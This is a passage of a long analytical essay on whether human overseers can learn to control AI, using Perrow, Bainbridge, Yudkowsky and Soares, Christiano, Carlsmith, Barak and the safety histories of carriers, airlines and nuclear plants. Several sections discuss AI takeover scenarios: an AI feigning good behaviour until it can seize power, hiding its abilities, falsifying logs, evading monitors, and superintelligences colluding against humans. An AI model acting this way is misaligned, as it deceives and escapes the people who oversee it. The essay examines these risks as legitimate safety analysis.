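| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 15.1% |

Two engines are safest here, and three are worse than one. Boeing used this type of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

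Even when a backup does no harm, its benefit is limited by common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states that no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. Dietterich proposes having several AI models examine the same problem, but if they learned from similar data, they may all make the same mistake.

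Sagan adds that people may take less care when they know someone else is also on guard, and may take bigger risks when they believe a backup will save them. He uses the second effect to explain the 1986 Challenger disaster. Four managers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal. The cold had weakened both seals. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a site that keeps adding guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure.

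### Bainbridge's ironies

Perrow and Sagan explain how systems can fail even when their operators are competent, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), explains how automation can make operators less competent. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where a designer who considers people unreliable tries to automate as much as possible. The operator still has to do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails.

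Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only watched for years may be a beginner again. This loss of skill through automation is called deskilling. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but a monitor who has to act at once can't prepare this way.

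Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that an operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since it is unclear what the operator should judge the decisions by if the company automated them because human judgment was not good enough.

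These points imply that operators perform worse as the machine improves. Each improvement gives them less practice and makes failures rarer, and therefore harder to watch for. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors never learned to. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She recommends time at the controls in every shift, or practice on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

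A system can become safer even as its operator gets worse. Suppose a machine needs rescuing 100 times a year and its operator succeeds 95 percent of the time, which leaves five failures a year. If engineers improve the machine until it needs rescuing once a year, and the operator's success rate falls to 50 percent, there is one failure every two years, a tenth of the earlier rate. Bainbridge's argument is therefore weak evidence that automation raises the number of accidents, but much stronger evidence against relying on a human overseer as the last defence when one failure would be intolerable.

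The opinion article *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, extends Bainbridge's argument to generative AI. It warns that people come to understand a system by working with it, and may never gain that understanding if the AI does most of the work. Bainbridge says that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient. Many AI developers would not welcome this remedy.

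### The dispute with the high-reliability researchers

*Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) replies to Perrow with the safety records of organisations like those in the Berkeley field studies. It argues from these records that training, culture and flexible authority can make up for a dangerous structure.

A safe record cannot by itself refute Perrow's theory, because he says that system accidents are rare, yet any accident seems to support it. He could also protect the theory by deciding that a safe system was never very complex. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he may have judged some systems' complexity and coupling partly from how often they had accidents, and that he saw no way to avoid this "possible circularity". He suggested testing his chart of complexity and coupling on new systems, with more rigorous concepts. Hopkins,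 in *The limits of normal accident theory*, also argues that the theory's terms are ill-defined and that it covers only a very small category of accidents. Perrow says that Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger were not system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes.

Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with accident rates. Airliners and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous corner but have had remarkably few accidents. Manufacturing is in the safest corner, yet oil refineries and chemical plants have had many. The airliner and nuclear weapon records are a real problem for Perrow. The manufacturing example is less convincing, because his chart places chemical plants in the dangerous corner, so he would expect their poor record.

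They also reject La Porte's counterexamples, arguing that those systems were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime, which is when the researchers visited, can delay or divert its aircraft. Dulac and colleagues add that La Porte and Consolini describe their organisations as having "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". By Perrow's definition, a system that its operators understand this well is not interactively complex.

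This objection weakens the case that operators will adapt to AI. If carriers and air traffic control were safe because they had slack and their staff understood them, we can learn little from them about systems that lack both. But it also undermines Perrow's pessimism. Leveson and colleagues accept his point about redundancy and reply that engineers have better methods, such as removing a hazard, simplifying a design or loosening the coupling. In the earlier example of an AI agent that pays suppliers, the one-day delay on payments loosens the coupling. This works because the company has time to wait, unlike an air-defence crew.

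### Ding's third explanation

Ding thinks both schools start too late. They study what happens after a military receives a system, although engineers make many safety-related decisions years earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found 70 to 90 percent of such decisions were made in the concept stage. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors build the system and operators test it near the end. By then, major changes cost too much, so known faults stay in place. Operators also receive confusing displays, and developers miss hazards that users would have spotted.

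The McCain's navigation system fits this account. Its developers did not consult the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment. Sailors told investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding traces two air-defence errors, by the cruiser USS Vincennes and by Patriot missile crews, to the same kind of process.

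For contrast, Ding describes the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, in which the military directed 2,627 flights. An Air Force unit, Kessel Run, had developed it through repeated trials with users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the unit used feedback from the people running the operation to make several fixes within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission and that an error would have had milder consequences than in his other cases. The comparison also doesn't account for how common each kind of software was. If most military software came from a waterfall process, most accidents would involve such software even if the process did not make accidents more likely. A fair test would compare accident rates across many programmes of both kinds.

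### Observations that would separate the accounts

The explanations overlap. Ding himself says that poor development can be the reason a military ends up with a complex, tightly coupled system. But they differ in what investigators should find:

| Account | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Accidents come from interactions nobody foresaw, even in well-run organisations | Systems that analysts rated complex and tightly coupled in advance run for decades without system accidents |
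| La Porte | With the same equipment, organisations that follow reliable practices have far fewer accidents | The practices make little difference once the equipment is the same |
| Bainbridge | Operators handle failures worse as failures become rarer, and improve with practice | Skills last for years without practice |
| Ding | Users knew of the fault before the accident, and early user involvement lowers accident rates | Most accidents involve faults that users could not have spotted |

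The McCain collision supplies some evidence for several of these accounts. The separate propeller controls added needless complexity, as Perrow would expect. Investigators found an acutely fatigued crew with too little training, which fits La Porte's emphasis on the organisation. The sailors' habit of switching off the touch screen supports Ding most directly, because it shows they knew about a hazard before anyone died. Choosing between the accounts would require comparisons that a single accident cannot provide, such as between ships with the same navigation system but differently trained crews, or between similar crews using different systems.

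## The case that AI is unlike anything operators have mastered

Perrow and his critics argue about systems that people ran for decades and repaired after accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think advanced AI belongs in a different reference class. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so operators could never learn from that failure. They do not expect today's systems to end humanity.

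### Probes, reactors and computer security

The book compares making a superintelligence safe with three unforgiving kinds of engineering. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains the purpose of each comparison. Space probes illustrate the difficulty of repair. A defect often appears only after launch, when nobody can reach the probe, and a fault in a superintelligence might likewise appear only after it had done great damage.

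Nuclear reactors illustrate the problems of speed and thin margins. In a chain reaction, each fission releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions each one causes. The reaction dies away if this factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, under the stands of a university sports ground. Fermi raised the factor to 1.0006 and predicted that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, reaching about 16,000 times its starting level, before he shut the pile down.

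The growth was that slow only because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from fission appear after a delay. If Fermi had raised the factor by roughly that much again, the reaction could have grown on the immediate neutrons alone. Suppose each generation of immediate neutrons lasts a thousandth of a second and is 1 percent larger than the one before. The reaction would then grow about 21,000-fold in one second, which is more than Fermi's pile grew in 28 minutes and too fast for any operator to react. *The Problem*, another statement of the case against building superintelligence, makes the related point about AI that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire.

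Fermi's pile had no containment building, and high-school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked its bricks. Yudkowsky and Soares say the pile was safe because Fermi understood the reaction in advance, and they think AI developers are very far from understanding their systems that well. They also admit that Fermi could have been wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb tested in 1954, wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert, and according to the supplement, the bomb had three times the expected yield.

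Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a nuclear plant therefore supports both sides. It shows that people can control a process too fast for them to react to, but Fermi's pile shows how much theory that control requires.

Computer security adds an intelligent opponent. An engineer who guards against accidents may be able to tolerate a fault that requires a one-in-a-billion coincidence, but an attacker looks for that coincidence and causes it on purpose. With a superintelligence, the attacker might be the system that the safeguards are supposed to contain. The carrier crews that the Berkeley group studied did not face this problem, because aircraft and deck machinery do not look for gaps in a crew's procedures.

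### When trial and error runs out

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on irretrievable failure develops the probe comparison using Viking 1, which NASA lost when a software update cut the link needed for repairs. He argues that a clever repair mechanism does not make a probe accessible, just as wings keep an aircraft up without removing its weight. One commenter objected that the Viking error happened on Earth, where more careful checking could have caught it.

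That objection is harder to make about Mars Observer. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, had vacuum chambers for testing, and understood the physics very well. But a test on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky grants that what NASA had learned earlier helped, and says it is why the mission almost worked.

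He uses the Maginot Line to answer people who take comfort from gradual change. France began building the fortifications in 1929, after hard lessons in the First World War. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which planners expected to delay an army for at least three days and probably a week. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes before France could respond adequately, and France fell. The invasion was gradual in that one battalion followed another and French soldiers could learn from each clash, but France had no time to rebuild the line before the next battalion arrived.

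Chernobyl illustrates how a small change in conditions can cause a disaster. The reactor's designers had a theory of why it would not explode, and the control room had handbooks. The design ran for years before one of the reactors exploded in 1986, during a safety test related to backup cooling. Yudkowsky argues that the change from weaker AI to superintelligence will be far larger than the change from normal operation to that test.

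However, another commenter on his essay says that at least two people had already calculated how this type of reactor could explode in those circumstances. According to the commenter, Soviet authorities considered the remedy too expensive, so the manuals instead prohibited operators from letting the reactor get close to that state. The control room didn't display the value that operators needed to comply. French commanders had also disregarded war games in which Germany attacked through the Ardennes. If these accounts are right, some people had learned the lesson in time, but their institutions failed to act on it. That is partly an organisational failure, which the practices of high-reliability organisations are supposed to prevent.

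### What a safe test leaves out

In another supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why lessons from weaker AI might not be enough. "Before" is the period when no AI system, or group of systems, could kill everyone, and "After" is the period when one could. Developers can test safely only Before, but their methods have to work After. A system that reasons correctly will conclude Before that it has no realistic chance of taking over, and After that it has one, and no safe test can remove this difference. If the system behaves well Before, that may be only because it has nothing to gain by behaving badly.

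Their example is someone deciding whether to make a co-worker named Bob dictator of a country. Trying him out as mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because the townspeople would be watching him and could remove him. He could behave perfectly there and still, once he controlled the army, order it to intimidate parliament. Yudkowsky similarly argues that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they would be safe with a billion.

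Developers could test a weaker AI by trying to fool it into believing that it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would test only an AI gullible enough to be fooled, and one with fake weapons rather than real ones. Developers would then need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and that theory would be untested where it mattered. Newton's physics had made a great many successful predictions, yet it fails for objects moving near the speed of light. Scientists had only small hints of this beforehand, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

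An AI system's behaviour can get worse even if the system doesn't change. *Context disaster*, an earlier account of this problem, describes hypothetical cases in which the same way of making decisions causes new trouble when circumstances change.

Yudkowsky denies ever proposing that developers rely on theory alone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he writes that he doesn't consider any of the difficulties impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He accepts that people learn from trial and error, but argues that they may not learn enough before the attempt that has to succeed.

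### Failures that leave survivors

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky's list the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but expects them to learn a lot beforehand from experiments and smaller failures. For example, researchers can study how a system might feign good behaviour while no system is yet capable enough for this to be fatal. Christiano also thinks developers will keep training AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so their methods need not keep working through one drastic jump. He doubts that a system could hide its abilities while it waited for a chance to take over, because training favours systems that do impressive things and would tend to eliminate one that held back.

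Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, agreed in a comment that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently. Suppose an AI agent falsifies a log but overlooks a second copy. Its overseers can then study the deception and test whether a change in training prevents it. This approach would not help if the first systems to attempt deception were already good at it, or if the change taught the agent only to check for second copies.

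People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but Christiano concedes that this will probably not happen with alignment until too late, which weakens the argument from past operators. He expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but has a smaller effect on the science. Marks is more hopeful because commercial pressure may force developers to solve some alignment problems early. For example, nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. That pressure would do less to prevent bad behaviour that appears only when a system can get away with it.

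The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), points out that having only one try is not alarming in itself. The first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water could contain deadly poison, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point about the Maginot Line, noting that Germany also had only one try at its attack and succeeded. Anyone arguing for doom therefore needs a separate reason to think failure is likely.

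Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complex technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, for instance, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Carlsmith says the central worry about AI is that developers cannot learn enough from such rehearsals. An AI might work against their attempts to discover its motives, a problem the Apollo engineers did not face.

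He also asks whether people could avoid a critical try, which he defines as one where AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. People might be able to prevent any single AI system from getting this advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. Groups of systems are a harder problem, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others, and all of them might cooperate against humans. Even without cooperating, many systems might seize power at about the same time if a war or disaster gave them all an opening.

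### How far the lessons carry over

The remaining disagreement is how far lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to systems strong enough to cause an irreversible failure. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* notes that two situations can differ and still be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not clearly explain why they expect a sharp divide between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is lethal. He argues that without a sharp jump in ability, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

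Gradual progress would help, but even a small increase in ability could make a system newly able to take over, and its incentives could then change abruptly.

Yudkowsky has offered a rough number for how much would carry over. He doubts that even two-thirds of the solutions developed on weaker systems would work on the first critical try, and he says two-thirds would not be enough. Whether it would be enough depends on how the solutions fit together. Suppose developers have five safeguards, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working:

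- If every safeguard is necessary, the chance of success is (2/3)⁵, or about 13 percent.
- If any one of them is sufficient, it is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or about 99.6 percent.
- If any one is sufficient but all five always work or fail together, an extreme case of common-cause failure, it is only two-thirds.

An intelligent adversary would look for a weakness that all the safeguards share.

By late 2026, AI laboratories had disclosed real but survivable incidents with AI agents. These are useful early failures by Christiano's and Marks's reasoning, because developers can find out what went wrong and test a remedy. But by Yudkowsky's reasoning, they all happened while people could still recover, so a remedy that worked for them might still fail against a system that people could no longer stop.

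### Barak's comparison with aviation

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, takes a more moderate position in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He uses aviation to show how safe a technology can become, but thinks AI is harder to make safe, for at least two reasons. Commercial flying took decades to become as safe as it is now, and AI developers do not have that long. Barak says AI might also go from the equivalent of bicycles to that of spaceships in the decade after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

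Aviation also has a clear outcome to measure, which is whether the aircraft landed safely. A general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. It might help a criminal, spread false information, or cause harm on its own initiative. A company could halve its count of harmful answers without knowing whether its agents had become more likely to misuse access to a customer's files.

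Barak expects future AI to be largely a scaled-up version of current models, so he thinks lessons from current models will remain relevant. For the same reason, he is sceptical of safety methods that show no sign of working yet. He also acknowledges that nobody knows how to make AI reliably follow its instructions when an adversary supplies part of its input.

He wants layers of protection in training, use and monitoring, and doesn't expect a single insight to solve these problems. He puts more weight on detecting misuse than on preventing it. Someone who seeks a model's help with a weapon needs only one attempt to succeed, but has to escape detection on every attempt. If a monitor has an independent 5 percent chance of catching each attempt, the chance of making 50 without being caught is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. Developers can also set a low threshold for flagging attempts, because a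 false alarm takes investigators' time but doesn't deny a legitimate user an answer.

This arithmetic works against anyone who has to try repeatedly, and could work against an AI agent that often misbehaves. It offers much less protection against an agent that waits and acts once. Detection also has to come early enough for someone to intervene, the problem Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise with their reactor comparison.

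Barak disagrees with them most sharply about what happens if a misaligned superintelligence appears. He argues that the damage it could do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak accepts that a lone superintelligence trying to destroy humanity would succeed, but he thinks people could survive one if aligned superintelligences controlled enough resources to contain it.

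Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that this arrangement would also have to work the first time, and that nobody knows how to make any of the superintelligences care about people. North Korea's rivals contain it to protect their own interests. Misaligned superintelligences might also restrain one another out of self-interest, but that would give them no reason to protect humans. Barak's arrangement therefore works only if enough of the systems are actually aligned, and developers would have to judge this largely from tests on weaker systems.

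## How carriers, airliners and nuclear plants became safer

As Barak says, commercial flying took decades to become safe, and so did carrier aviation and nuclear power. If they became safer because operators gradually mastered machines that stayed much the same, people who oversee AI might learn to master it too. But if engineers kept changing the machines until ordinary crews could run them safely, the history is better evidence about engineering than about operators.

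### The Navy's losses

The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 aircrew in 1954, according to *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* (Rubel, 2010). Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that they lost seven aircraft in 2015, a 111-fold decrease.

The Navy had a much smaller air fleet by 2015, so part of the fall comes from less flying. Accident rates per flight hour correct for this. Rubel, a retired naval aviator, puts the rate well above 50 per 100,000 hours in 1954 and normally at one or less by 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward Zero Mishaps* gives higher 2006 rates of 1.55 for the Navy and 1.90 for the Marine Corps. By these figures, an hour of naval flying became roughly 30 to 50 times safer. The comparison is approximate because the services classify accidents partly by the cost of the damage and have changed the threshold over time.

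Counting only destroyed aircraft avoids that problem. StrategyPage's *Naval Air* (2002) reports 972,000 flight hours for the Navy and Marine Corps in the year after September 2001. If they flew about as much in 2015, they lost about 0.7 aircraft per 100,000 hours. *US Navy Crash Stats*, a forum discussion that quotes a book, lists 599 carrier jets destroyed in 790,399 hours in 1956, or about 76 per 100,000. At that rate, a pilot who flew 200 hours in a year had about a 15 percent chance of losing the aircraft.

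Rubel dates the end of the Navy's transition to jets to the late 1980s, when its accident rate fell to the Air Force's level. Between 1949 and 1988 the Navy and Marine Corps lost almost 12,000 aircraft of all types and more than 8,500 aircrew, mostly in accidents. They accepted these losses partly because the Navy feared Soviet jet bombers and feared that the new US Air Force would take over nuclear attack and leave carriers without a purpose. The Navy therefore ordered jets into production before test pilots had finished testing them. Rubel quotes a pilot from a night-fighter squadron of the early 1950s who recalled that when a detachment left for a carrier, nobody expected all of its aircraft to come back.

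### Dividing the credit

Practice alone does not seem to have made naval flying safe. By the end of the Second World War, naval aviators had flown propeller aircraft for more than 30 years. These aircraft were fairly simple and all handled in much the same way, yet Rubel says the accident rate up to the war was hardly lower than in the early jet era.

The aircraft also changed a great deal. Rubel writes that in 1946 nobody knew a fast jet needed an ejection seat, backup hydraulics or a system to damp unwanted pitching and yawing. Designers learned this by trial and error, building a series of jets that each corrected faults in earlier ones. Twenty-two Navy fighters made their first flights between 1945 and 1959, about one every eight months, compared with only five in the next 46 years.

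The ships changed too. During the Korean War, a carrier group tried to move 64 Panther jets from one carrier to another in heavy seas. The jets began to run out of fuel, and the weather had closed the airfields ashore. A staff officer remembered that "we broke up those planes in some numbers" while getting them aboard. He blamed the size of the ship, the nature of the aircraft and the straight deck. On a straight deck, a pilot whose hook missed the arresting cables ran into a barrier or, at worst, into parked aircraft.

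The angled deck points the landing strip off to one side, so a pilot who misses the cables can take off and try again. In Perrow's terms, this loosened the coupling. In May 1954 the Navy approved a programme to refit its carriers with angled decks. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* reports general agreement that this British invention made carrier flying safer, as did the steam catapult and a mirror system that shows pilots whether they are on the correct glide path.

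Procedures were slower to change. Before jets, instructors passed on their own techniques and pilots flew largely by feel. Rubel says the Navy's culture lagged behind its technology by more than a decade, with terrible results. In 1961 the Navy introduced NATOPS, a programme that set a standard way to operate each type of aircraft. By then it was also training pilots on a particular type of aircraft before they joined a squadron that flew it.

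*Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011) reports that the Navy cut its rate of major accidents by more than half between 1958 and 1963. This supports the optimists more than the forty-year total does, because the Navy was then flying some of the most challenging new aircraft in its history. But nobody can tell how much each reform contributed, because so much changed at once. Dunn's *Gear Up, Mishaps Down* lists nine causes, including leadership, aviation medicine, maintenance, better aircraft, angled decks and NATOPS. Few of the nine required pilots to work out for themselves how to fly jets safely.

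Later figures also suggest that machines improved faster than people. Shappell and Wiegmann, in *U.S. Naval Aviation Mishaps, 1977-92*, found that accidents from mechanical and environmental causes fell steadily, while those from human error fell much more slowly. The two categories overlap because, according to Rubel, design problems caused or worsened many of the errors that investigators attributed to aircrew. An aircraft that is easier to fly will have fewer accidents attributed to human error, even if its pilots are no better.

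Experience with an older machine could be a handicap. When the Navy replaced the propeller-driven S-2 Tracker with the S-3 Viking jet, Rubel saw the most senior pilots struggle most. Some quit, had accidents or failed their flight checks. Overseers who know one generation of AI well may have the same difficulty with the next if it behaves differently.

### Airlines and shared mistakes

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has estimated airline passengers' worldwide risk of death per boarding. It was about one in 350,000 in 1968–77, one in 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk roughly halved every decade, so no single reform can explain the whole improvement.

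Much of the airlines' progress came from crews learning from other crews' mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a hill near Dulles airport, outside Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA. In 1976 the government set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots can admit mistakes without reporting them to their regulator.

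Investigators also changed how crews work together. In December 1978 a United captain circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. His crew knew fuel was running low but did not warn him forcefully enough, and the aircraft ran out and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines then began training captains to listen and junior crew to speak up. Flight Safety Australia describes a set phrase, "Captain, you must listen!", that a junior pilot can use before a warning of extreme danger.

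Simulators let crews practise engine failures and other emergencies that would be too dangerous to rehearse in flight. Pilots learned from this practice, and airlines keep sending them back because, as Bainbridge argued, unused skills fade. But engines also became more reliable over the same decades, and planes gained automatic warnings of high ground and nearby aircraft. An operator with a warning system doesn't need to be as vigilant, and we can't tell from the accident rate alone how much of the improvement came from training and how much from equipment.

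### What the operators at Three Mile Island could not see

The accident that led Perrow to his theory began before dawn on 28 March 1979, when pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened, as it should have, to lower the pressure in the cooling system. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

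The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had been sent the electrical signal to close. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. Normally, a high level there meant that the reactor had plenty of water. With a leak at the top of the tank and steam forming elsewhere, the level in the tank rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were cooling the core. More than a hundred alarms went off, and about half the core melted.

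The operators in this accident failed while roughly following their instruments and training. Simulator practice had not prepared them, because the programmers had not included an accident of this kind.

The industry also had an earlier warning. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to send operators new instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

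After the accident, plants installed instruments that showed whether a relief valve was actually open and how close the cooling water was to boiling. Operators got new emergency procedures based on symptoms, such as water close to boiling, so they could protect the core before they knew what had gone wrong. The regulator later required simulators that matched each plant's own control room. In December 1979, the companies that ran the plants founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams visit plants, compare them with the best performers and report privately to the chief executives. The companies had a strong motive to cooperate because another meltdown at any plant could have closed them all.

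Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. Events that the regulator classed as significant fell from around two per reactor a year in the mid-1980s to around 0.1 by the late 1990s. These figures suggest that crews and maintenance staff were causing or allowing far fewer disturbances in the same reactors. They are better evidence of organisational learning than the Navy's record, because the Navy was replacing its aircraft as it learned.

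This record is weaker evidence about meltdowns. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. But if the true rate were one in 1,500 reactor-years, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. With about 95 reactors, that rate would mean a meltdown every 16 years on average. In Japan, three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, more than 30 years after Three Mile Island.

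### Air traffic control and the Washington collision

Air traffic control was one of the Berkeley group's three original cases. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates such accidents.

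The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes several defences that failed within about two minutes. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to split the work. He told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor radio reception kept them from hearing that it was circling towards a different runway. The helicopter's instructor pilot had not positively identified the jet among the lights of several aircraft, but said they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which would make the crew responsible for keeping clear of it.

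About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller again asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a radio switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned its pilots of traffic, but designers had set it not to issue climb or descend instructions below 900 feet, where false alarms were common. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

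These failures mattered so much because the helicopter route left almost no space between helicopters and landing jets. Homendy (2026) told Congress, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that a helicopter over the river's eastern shore at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching that runway. The gap was smaller if the helicopter strayed west or the jet came in low. On the night of the accident, the helicopter was above its permitted height, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

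Controllers had recognised the danger years earlier. A near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area in 2013 led a group of them to propose moving or eliminating that part of the route. The group made further proposals in later years, and members recalled hearing little from senior managers about why these were not adopted. The group also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

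There was also plenty of data. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. Radar records for January 2018 to February 2025 contain 348 encounters in which a helicopter on one of two river routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane. From June 2022 to May 2025, an automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport as possible risks. FAA reviewers, who mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none as near midair collisions. The FAA also could not produce records of the annual route reviews that its rules required.

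Safety reporting, a practice researchers had admired in high-reliability organisations, was therefore still working at the tower. Controllers told investigators that they felt comfortable filing reports, and filed 520 between January 2011 and August 2023. But some staff elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final. Roberts and her colleagues studied people who did the work and the managers close to them. At Washington, people at that level understood the hazard, but only people higher up could redraw the route.

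The controllers' adaptability also contributed. As traffic grew, they relied more on visual separation and sent more arrivals to the second runway, a habit the tower's operations manager described as "making it work". Each uneventful evening made the arrangement seem safer. Homendy testified that after a pilot's promise to keep clear has worked many times, a controller finds it harder to notice when it is failing, especially under a heavy workload. An observer visiting the tower in 2024 might have seen a skilled team coping well with difficult conditions.

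The collision supports Leveson and colleagues' view that air traffic control was safe because it kept space between aircraft, since there was very little space between them along this part of the river. The FAA removed this section of the route from its charts six weeks after the collision, but had not acted in the almost twelve years after the 2013 near miss.

Before the collision, American airlines had gone almost 16 years without a crash that killed more than one person on a passenger flight. One collision does not cancel decades of improvement, but it suggests that an organisation that has learned to be safe may not stay safe as conditions change.

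### Conditions that the successes shared

Carriers, airliners and nuclear plants had six conditions in common, though none of them had all six all the time:

- The machine was stable enough for lessons to last. A type of airliner or reactor stays in service for decades, and the Navy introduced few new fighters after 1959.
- Engineers knew the physics. They could calculate the load on an arresting cable, and after Three Mile Island they could explain exactly why the water level had misled the crew.
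- Operators practised often, on the real machine or on a simulator.
- They got quick feedback. A carrier pilot knows within seconds whether the hook caught a cable, and a landing signal officer, who watches from the deck, grades the landing.
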